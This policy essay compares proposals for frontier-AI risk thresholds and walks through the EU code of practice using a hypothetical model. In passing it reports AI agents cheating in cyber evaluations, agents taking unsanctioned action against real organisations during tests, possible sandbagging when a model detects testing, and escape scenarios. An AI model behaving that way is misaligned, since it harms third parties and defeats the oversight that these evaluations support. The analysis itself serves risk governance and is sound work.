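Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the red and yellow lines to models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyber attack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, a risk that OpenAI's framework doesn't track. A warning that most models set off does little to help a regulator decide which model to examine first, but it may still be correct, because a danger could appear in several models at once.

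The laboratory later made its hacking tests harder, adding 17 scenarios by February 2026, according to version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform. In August 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The framework's second version came out in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted its lines to models with published weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Developers can release the full weights of a green model. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, and a red model can't be released until its developer has re-evaluated it. Developers must judge a model by what it could do after further training by a well-resourced team,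 and must use lower capability thresholds than they would for a monitored service.

Concordia AI and Z.AI set the threshold by weighing together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from its use, potential misusers and capabilities exceeds what society can withstand. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. Since published weights reach every country at once, a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared. This approach is realistic about risk, but it relies on the developer's overall judgement, and two developers could easily disagree.

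Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also wants developers to act early but would have them look for narrower capabilities. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), he proposes thresholds based on "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. His example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Experts would break each dangerous capability into its precursors and order them by how close they come to catastrophe. Each company would then name the precursors at which its safeguards would be required.

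Testers could agree more easily on whether a model has a small precursor skill than on whether it gives "meaningful" help. But a model can have a skill that is necessary for causing harm without being dangerous. For example, it needs some chemistry to help make a nerve agent, but it also needs chemistry to help with homework. Only precursors that appear late on the route to harm make good triggers, and experts need to understand that route well to identify them. Pistillo accepts that experts may disagree about the route, and suggests starting with the parts they agree on.

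He would also have developers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. They would do this at least before further development, internal use and release. If a model plausibly had a listed precursor and the developer couldn't show that the model was safe, work would stop. This deals with many of the false alarms, because developers can rebut them with evidence. Anthropic's current policy similarly asks for a strong argument that risk is contained, though Anthropic doesn't have to address an outside list of precursors and usually judges the argument itself.

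### Numbers, scenarios or capabilities

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common scale. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the results, proposes sorting systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

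Caputo and colleagues rank three ways to define the tiers. They say developers should use numbers for severity and likelihood wherever they can. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, as they are for loss of control, developers should use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. For example, a lower tier might be a model that escapes a test environment, and the top tier a model that also keeps itself running elsewhere. Capability thresholds come last, for risks that fit neither method. Koessler and her co-authors recommend nearly the reverse for now, that developers base decisions mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates as support.

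Caputo and colleagues think numerical risk estimates should start with cyber attacks. Security specialists already record incidents, and AI will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, so small harms should give warning of large ones. But when SaferAI tried to estimate cyber risk in the same year, the estimates from its human and simulated experts differed in places by a factor of more than ten. If the easiest case is that uncertain, standards will have to define most tiers by scenarios and capabilities instead of numbers for some years.

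To allow for uncertainty, the proposal would add a safety buffer below each boundary. The buffer would be wider where measurement is poorer, and wider again in the upper tiers. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release, because a new attacker or a new way around the safeguards can move an unchanged model into a higher tier. Government institutes would supply information about attackers, since companies know little about them.

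Caputo and colleagues leave open how a risk tier should determine which safeguards are required. Under a risk budget, a developer could choose any mix of measures that reduced the risk enough. It might, for instance, compare a refusal technique that cuts harmful answers by 10% at a cost of $500,000 with cheaper options. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe measures for each tier regardless of cost. A budget encourages developers to find better safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. Until then, a regulator can more easily check compliance with a prescribed list, at least for measures such as protecting the model's weights.

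Caputo and colleagues also differ from the Berkeley researchers on how to treat benefits. They would eventually allow a system's benefits to be weighed against its risks, perhaps even to justify releasing a high-risk system, though they consider the comparison too hard to make at present. The Berkeley researchers allow such trade-offs only when the risk is below the intolerable level.

### Who should set the thresholds

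The Berkeley centre has also published *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a manual that adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, to the largest models. Its minimum steps for developers include setting risk-tolerance thresholds, checking them before each major investment in a model, and tracking important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. It also repeats NIST's advice that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. Most of the manual's provisions are process requirements, and each developer still chooses its own risk tolerance.

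In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, published a month later, the Berkeley researchers (all of whom also worked on the manual) argue that industry alone cannot be trusted to set the risk tolerance. They want regulators to set it and developers to prove that they meet it. They cite a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97% thought an immediate halt after a breach was technically feasible.

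Caputo and colleagues also leave the question of acceptable risk to governments and public deliberation. This agreement counts for less than it might seem, because the groups overlap. Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote the Oxford memo, and the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues has authors from Oxford, Berkeley, SaferAI and Concordia AI.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gives governments the largest role. Its *AI risk thresholds*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, calls on countries to agree international thresholds, as they do for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Until better thresholds exist, countries would use three capabilities (help with making biological agents, self-replication, and a model's ability to alter and improve its own code) and an upper limit on training computation. Expert consensus would be enough to begin with,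 as it has been in food safety and radiology. Later summits would revise the thresholds, and by the end of 2025 each country would have a regulator to apply them.

CFG doesn't specify what must happen when a model reaches a threshold, which is a serious gap. Its wording is also loose, because a model that rewrites the software used to train its successor arguably improves its own code. METR already attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI.

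The Berkeley researchers argue that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poor one. This also counts against a single worldwide figure, because countries may reasonably tolerate different risks. But a model released in one country soon reaches others, so governments could perhaps agree on a common minimum and let each country be stricter.

Pistillo prefers standards bodies because they bring together companies, governments and universities, and laws can cite their documents. He acknowledges that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, so he would have the Frontier Model Forum agree on a preliminary list first. As a precedent, he points to a standard for the energy efficiency of servers that a small consortium wrote and ISO/IEC later adopted. This precedent is encouraging for speed, but the Forum's members are the developers that the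 list would constrain, and the first draft often determines what a later committee discusses.

| Proposal | Risks covered | Form of threshold | Who sets it | What happens when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Eight, from weapons to job losses | Descriptions of abilities and outcomes, with blanks for numbers | Regulators, with wide consultation | A halt or stronger risk management, depending on the threshold |
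| Barrett and colleagues | Misuse, accidents and harm to society | Left to the developer | Developer | Work stops if the risk is unacceptable |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Includes cyber attack, biology, persuasion and loss of control | Outcomes (red lines) and warning indicators (yellow lines) | The two organisations, for developers to adopt | Yellow: more safeguards and oversight. Red: limits on development or release |
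| Caputo and colleagues | Any serious risk from advanced AI | Expected harm if possible, then scenarios, then capabilities | Governments and the public | Safeguards until the risk is acceptable, otherwise no release |
| Pistillo | High-impact capabilities, such as scheming | Precursory capabilities | Standards bodies, after the Frontier Model Forum | A safety case, or a pause |
| CFG | Biology, self-replication, self-improvement | Capabilities plus training computation | Governments, by international agreement | Oversight by national regulators, with no set response |

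### What has been taken up

The Shanghai and Concordia thresholds have been put into practice the most. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models against them, and Z.AI has helped write a joint framework that adapts them to its own kind of release. Z.AI also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, first to vetted security partners and then to other users through its service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The release followed the approach the joint framework recommends, but the framework appeared three months later, so the release doesn't show that it changed a decision.

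The Berkeley weapons threshold resembles several companies' policies mainly because it draws on them. The paper's argument for a wider safety margin for models with published weights has had more influence, and Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the paper when they make the same point. Barrett and colleagues wrote their manual to help developers follow existing standards, and it remains voluntary guidance.

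Companies have not adopted a common scale like the one Oxford proposed. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that their frameworks still differed in how they define tiers and thresholds. The EU's code of practice uses tiers, but its drafts already included them before the Oxford memo appeared in June 2025. The code defines its tiers mainly by capability, the method that Caputo and colleagues rank last. In an earlier draft, which Pistillo quotes, tiers were to be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible.

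Pistillo's list of precursors has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or the European draft on risk management, all of which let the organisation set its own criteria.

CFG's proposal has fared worst, although 27 nations had promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that a new campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on enforceable limits. The Future Society, a policy organisation that helped launch the campaign, later brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to identify unacceptable risks. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that a United Nations scientific panel was still arguing in July 2026 that shared thresholds were urgently needed.

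## Can the companies' thresholds be reduced to one common minimum?

A common minimum threshold that every large developer could accept would achieve less than a worldwide limit on risk, but it might come sooner. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimums for cyber attack, biological weapons and automated AI research. They also want a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached them. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. Outside auditors could compare companies straight away, but enforcement would have to wait for a body with the power to demand evidence and impose penalties.

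Their main reason is competition, since a company with weak thresholds puts pressure on the others to relax theirs. The companies' existing thresholds are also a weak basis for a common minimum. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies, and six scored 10% or less on showing that their paired thresholds keep risk within a tolerance.

### A completed attack as the floor for cyber

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, classed it as High for cyber attack, added safeguards and opened a scheme for vetted users. In the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so it did not require a response. Under a common minimum, both models would have needed extra safeguards.

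The simulated attack is "The Last Ones", which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test whether a model can carry out a long intrusion by itself. The model must complete 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

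The lowest floor that Anterola and colleagues propose is a rate of full completions above zero. Testers would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and the computing budget, which is 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Fixing the budget matters because models get further with more tokens, and AISI has found no level at which the gains stop. A model that fails all ten runs at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, and criminals could use more tokens than the test allows.

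Anterola and colleagues chose zero because they would have had to justify any other figure, such as 5%. No model released before 2026 had finished the simulation, so they regard the first completions as a real change in what models can do.

The evidence for that clean break is weaker than it looks in their table of results. The table lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with no completions in 15 runs, but only five of those runs had the full 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail five runs in a row about a third of the time.

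### Why the rule doesn't guard against luck

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is about 0.03 to 0.56. Under the proposed rule, a model needs safeguards when the lower end of its interval is above zero. Anterola and colleagues added this condition so that the verdict wouldn't depend on one noisy run.

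Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero is the same as counting any success. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so one success puts the lower end above zero however many other runs fail. The lower end is 0.25% for 1 success in 10 runs and 0.0025% for 1 in 1,000. Extra runs also make a lucky success more likely. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and so reaching the floor, in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100.

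To guard against luck, the standard has to name a success rate that is too low to matter and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it. If that rate is 5%, a model needs at least 3 successes in 10 runs to count as over the floor, or at least 4 if the rate is 10%. This table applies the stated rule and the 5% version to results that AISI and OpenAI reported.

| Model | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate | Lower end above zero? | Lower end above 5%? |
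|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5, as OpenAI reported | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5, as AISI reported | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Yes | Yes |

The two rows for GPT-5.5 show that a single run can change the result. Anterola and colleagues took 2 successes from OpenAI's system card, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3. The stated rule gives the same result for both figures, an advantage of its simplicity, but the 5% rule gives opposite results.

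The stricter rule would also miss too much with only 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get 3 or more successes only about a third of the time. With 50 runs, the 5% rule would require 7 successes, and the same model would reach that about nine times in ten. Fifty runs would be affordable at about $4,250, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

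There is a reasonable argument for keeping the rule that any success counts, since a criminal can afford to fail nine times at $85 an attempt. But a company that keeps this rule should know that it is precautionary, and the number of runs then matters even more. With only 10 runs, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would go undetected 60% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it requires 59 runs.

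A standard could combine the two by requiring 50 runs from the start, a review of the record of any success, and safeguards once seven runs succeed. The review is needed because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that finished by exploiting a flaw in the simulation hasn't shown that it can attack a company. Extra runs also carry risk, however. During one of AISI's routine cyber tests in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

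### Whether the floor still separates models

In spring 2026 the floor separated two models from all the rest, but by summer it no longer did. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, counted four closed models that had finished the simulation, the two most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

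Under the stated rule, a single success puts Kimi K3 in the same group as the strongest American models, although it reached step 17 on average and they reached step 28.5. On a separate test of attacks on a browser component, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the floor is meant to mark where a model starts to need protection, that grouping may be right, since Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended network by itself. The floor can't be used to rank models above that point.

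Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and Moonshot AI later published the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The "enhanced safeguards" that the floor triggers would therefore have to include not publishing the weights, but the proposal doesn't say so.

The simulation is still a useful test for models below the floor. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, stalled at about step 11. Other tests are needed to compare models above the floor. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI engaged, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The floor would treat two such models alike if both finished the simulation even once.

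Anterola and colleagues expected this, and their floor is the lowest of several. Higher floors would cover a model finding unknown software flaws and autonomously breaking into well-defended targets. They are right to separate these two abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model got better at finding flaws but remains well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. But the proposal names only candidate tests for the higher floors, not the scores at which those floors would apply. The simulation can't supply these scores. AISI warned in April 2026 that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and a later version of Mythos Preview then finished AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI is building networks with active defences, which a floor for 2027 models will probably have to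 use.

Mythos Preview's completions rose from 3 to 6 between two versions of the same model. Any common minimum would therefore have to apply to each substantial update as well as each launch.

### How far access would have to fall

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to estimate how much the danger from a model like Mythos Preview depends on who can use it. They start with an outside study's estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this damage among ten kinds of attack, from password theft to the sabotage of a whole country's systems, and estimate how many extra attacks such a model would allow if anyone could use it through a public service. The expected extra damage totals $67.9 billion a year.

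They then multiply the harm by an exposure figure for each form of release, with public access set to 1.

| Form of release | Exposure, relative to public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
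| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect the attacker's skill, because a petty criminal rarely passes an identity check but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of public exposure (1 ÷ 67.9).

Anterola and colleagues describe the exposure figures as their own priors, or starting guesses, and no measurement supports them. They offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any company's vetting achieves it. The added harm from vetted access is less than a hundredth of that from a filtered public service, and the $1 billion line falls between the two. Whether a company's scheme passes therefore depends almost entirely on its exposure, which nobody has measured. The result also depends on the assumed baseline cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime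 costs $100 billion a year, access may be as high as 7.4% of public exposure, but if it costs $1 trillion, access must fall to 0.7%.

The figure for published weights probably understates the difference, because the weights can't be recalled and an annual total leaves out the harm they may do in later years.

The $67.9 billion covers only extra attacks, at the success rates of attackers who have AI, and assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If they also used it, and succeeded at the study's AI-assisted rates on the six more common kinds of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion and the permitted exposure about 0.6%. Other assumptions raise the harm estimate. The study assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI, and that attackers succeed against real companies as often as they do on an undefended practice network. It puts that success rate at 60%, but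 its alternative estimate, built up stage by stage, is 8.4%.

The calculated result also depends little on whether a model is under the floor. By the study's figures, a public model that never finishes the simulation still adds $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing and fraud, so it would fail the $1 billion test by a factor of about 50 while remaining under the floor. Anterola and colleagues say that the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures, which would give it little support.

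### An annual total against a single disaster

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe partly by $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The study compares it with the yearly total from many incidents, but acknowledges the mismatch and treats the figure as a rough reference. For example, 100,000 account thefts at $10,000 each would add up to $1 billion, but none of them would be a catastrophe under the law.

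Only two of the ten kinds of attack do at least $1 billion of damage on average when they succeed. By the study's figures, a publicly available model would add about one such success every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million, but some would exceed $1 billion, so the true rate of billion-dollar attacks would be higher. Even then, the risk would be very different from $67.9 billion of mostly ordinary crime.

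A standard should therefore say which of the two it is meant to limit. A yearly total is the right measure for mass fraud, but $1 billion is then an arbitrary limit, only 0.2% of the damage that criminals are thought to do already. To guard against catastrophe, the standard should instead limit the yearly chance of a single very large attack. The study has few data on such attacks, and that part of its model received the least effort because it contributes so little to the total.

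### Why the method gives no number for biology

The same method produced no common minimum for biology, although biology had looked like the easier case. The three companies' lower thresholds all describe helping people with limited training to make known weapons, so a common wording would be simple to write.

The reason is partly that an attacker has to complete several stages, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each. If planning succeeds 20% of the time and production 1% of the time, both succeed 0.2% of the time, and a model that made planning certain could raise that only to 1%. Help with information therefore matters less when a physical step is the obstacle. However, the chance of success is higher when a step can be done in more than one way. Three independent methods that each work 1% of the time give a nearly 3% chance of completing the step. Laboratory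 automation may also weaken the physical obstacles over time.

The larger reason is that nobody can check the inputs to estimates of biological risk. Researchers can compare an estimate for cyber attack with breach reports and known flaws. But successful sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties by imagining attacks that never happened. Better panels would make these guesses more consistent, but there is no record to correct them against.

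There is also no biological test equivalent to the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that the best models haven't yet mastered, that several companies or outsiders have validated, and that covers the whole route to harm. The best models score near the top on written questions about planning, so those questions no longer distinguish between models. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only one stage of that route. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole route, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them.

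Those trials also show how unstable the evidence is. Participants scored 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model might also detect that it is being tested and give weaker help than it could.

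The study describes a future common minimum. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the harder physical stages, and a computer would combine the estimates many times. Safeguards would be required if the 90th percentile of the results passed a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success, so a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough. When experts know less, their estimates are wider and a model passes the ratio sooner, which would give developers a reason to gather better evidence.

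Like any percentage limit, a ratio has the defect of treating the doubling of a tiny risk the same as the doubling of a large one. Because the study gives no figure for how many people try or how many would die, the common minimum would no longer limit expected harm.

### A break in the rate of AI progress

For automated AI research, the study replaces expected harm with speed, because no one knows how to link faster research to a particular number of casualties. The resulting floor is the only one in the study that an outsider could compute today from published scores.

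Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be read as requiring the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's requires progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also yields an extra year, because three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress instead of three. Anterola and colleagues take the faster, shorter version as the common minimum, which is met when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

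To apply it, a tester needs a score that covers several years and isn't near its maximum. The proposed score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The tester fits a trend to a fixed past period, such as 2024, and compares it with the gain between the company's newest record-setting model and one at least three months older. The period has to stay fixed because a trend updated with recent gains would rise along with progress, and the tester might never detect a break from it.

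They worked through Mythos Preview with index scores that Anthropic had published:

- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on 24 November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 on 7 April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
- Two earlier Anthropic models give a normal rate of 16.4 points a year.
- The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor of 5. It would have had to score about 175.

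The example shows how lenient the common floor is. A company that progressed at 2.66 times its normal rate for a year would exceed Anthropic's doubling threshold without reaching the floor. It could run at four times its normal rate indefinitely, gaining three extra years of progress every year, and still not reach it. This is odd for a minimum derived partly from a threshold about doubling. Even the top of METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration in autumn 2026 is well below 5, so Anthropic would probably not have reached the common floor when it declared its own threshold met in November.

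A better floor could count the extra progress. If safeguards became due once a company gained a year's worth of progress beyond the trend within any twelve months, a company moving at twice the normal rate would reach the floor after twelve months, at three times the rate after six, and at five times after three. At the rate of Mythos Preview, it would take about seven months. This keeps the equivalence that justified the original floor and closes the gap below five times the normal rate.

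Either version has weaknesses that a standard would have to address. The score is backward-looking, since a model's gains come from work done before it existed and any help it gives to research shows up only in its successors. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a model's release, because the calculation uses release dates. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date on which staff first had the model, but only an auditor could confirm it. The index also doesn't show whether AI caused the gain or the company simply bought more computing power. They argue that the cause matters less than it seems, because rapid progress from any source shortens the time available to prepare for every other risk.

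The company thresholds used to set the floor also keep changing. The study quotes version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, but version 3.4 had been in force for twelve days when the study appeared. A standards body that adopted such a floor would do better to set a fixed number on its own authority than to derive it again each time a company rewrites its policy.

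## What does the EU code of practice require?

A common minimum for frontier models would need a body that can demand evidence and impose penalties. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and uses them through its AI Office. Most of the largest developers have chosen to meet their legal duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The code contains ten commitments on safety and security. Under the fourth, a developer must set its own measurable levels of capability, use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.

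### Whom it covers and what following it proves

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act determines mainly by training computation. Systemic risk means a danger that is specific to the most advanced models, can spread widely and has a significant effect on the EU market. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to draft the code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be in this group, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

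Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article doesn't specify how thoroughly they must do this, and the chapter describes one way to do it.

Following the code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use the code to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. However, the code's opening page says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find that a company that followed every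 step had broken the law.

### One model from first test to release

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. Its previous model is on the market and is competent at hacking, but no better than that.

The company must finish a written framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that Heron will be one of the most advanced models, and at least two weeks before Heron goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

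The framework must cover four risks whatever the model is like: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each of the four it has to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. For cyber attack, the company might write these:

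| Tier | What the model can do | Measured by | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a skilled user with single steps of an attack | Score on hacking exercises | Training to refuse, monitoring |
| 2 | Complete an attack on an undefended network | At least 7 successes in 50 simulated attacks | Filters, with full hacking help for vetted customers only |
| 3 | Complete an attack on a defended network | At least 7 successes in 50 harder simulations | No outside access until the company has stronger safeguards |

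The previous model is in tier 1, so the company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond that tier. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. For example, it might give a 30% chance of a tier 2 model by March and a 70% chance by September, assuming its computing power keeps growing at the present rate. The forecast is useful because safeguards take time to build, as OpenAI found with Astra in August 2026.

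While Heron is in training, the company runs tests that need few resources and are often automated, at trigger points it has set and justified in the framework. It can define these by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or who has access. Heron's company tests after each doubling of computation and again before staff can use the model. A company can check whether it has reached triggers like these before anyone runs a dangerous test. There was no such trigger when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. When a model reaches a trigger point, the code requires a test, and a more thorough assessment if the result calls for it, but it doesn't require the company to contain the model more tightly.

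At the third trigger point, Heron completes the simulated attack in 2 of 50 runs. Its predecessor never completed it. The company looks more closely and carries out the full assessment before release.

The developer begins by writing scenarios, such as a criminal gang using Heron to lock the records of several hospitals. It then traces the steps by which the gang could succeed, which the code calls systemic risk modelling. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm based on this modelling, incident records, forecasts, expert interviews and thorough tests that try to bring out everything the model can do. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a 1–3% chance a year of €100–500 million in damage, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

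In the thorough tests, Heron succeeds in 5 of 50 runs, two short of tier 2. But Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin to allow for a model that improves after the test, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The company had decided to treat 4 or more successes as tier 2, so Heron is in tier 2 and needs that tier's safeguards.

A company can still release a model that reaches a tier. Under Measure 4.2, Heron's company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before continuing, by adding safeguards, assessing the model again and, where necessary, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it. The company installs the filters, vets the customers who want full hacking help, repeats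 the assessment and finds the remaining risk acceptable. It must also find each of the other risks, and all of them together, acceptable.

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used, and state what would make that justification fail. For Heron, this might be the discovery of a trick that reliably defeats the filters. The report also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any reports by outside evaluators. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit an interim version with the justification by the day of release.

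The company must update the report when there is serious doubt about the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months unless little has changed. If the company later gives Heron new tools that materially change what the model can do, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

At no point does the company need the AI Office's permission. The office receives the reasoning for the release and may object afterwards.

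### What the code fixes and what it leaves open

A competitor could have a model with the same abilities as Heron but start its second tier at 25 successes in 50, with a margin of five. Its model would also succeed in 5 runs, stay in tier 1 and go on sale without the filters. Both companies' tiers would have the correct form, because they are based on capability, can be measured and include a higher tier that the model hasn't reached.

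| Matter | Fixed by the code | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four named ones, plus a search for others | Which others count as systemic |
| Tiers | Based on capabilities, measurable, at least one not yet reached | How many, which tests, which scores |
| Safety margin | The uncertainties it must allow for | Its width |
| Estimate of risk | Covers both probability and severity | Words or numbers |
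| Acceptable risk | Criteria described, justified and applied before release | How much risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | Described in advance for each tier | Mostly, which ones |

For risks outside the four, the company can use other criteria if tiers don't suit. For the four, it can't.

The AI Office has grounds to object if a company's tiers are laxer than its competitors'. Tiers have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, judged by best practice, the state of the art or something better. Best practice means the methods that providers of frontier models accept as the best available, and the state of the art goes beyond that. A company whose second tier starts at 25 successes would therefore have trouble justifying it if its competitors all start theirs at 7. If every company moved to 25, the AI Office would have to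 rely on other research to show that the tier was too high. The code holds each company to the practice of the more careful part of the industry, but it sets no fixed threshold that is independent of industry practice.

A company can also change its tiers by updating its framework, as long as it records how and why in a changelog. It can do this even shortly before a model is due. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold. The AI Office would see such a change, and the company would have to defend it.

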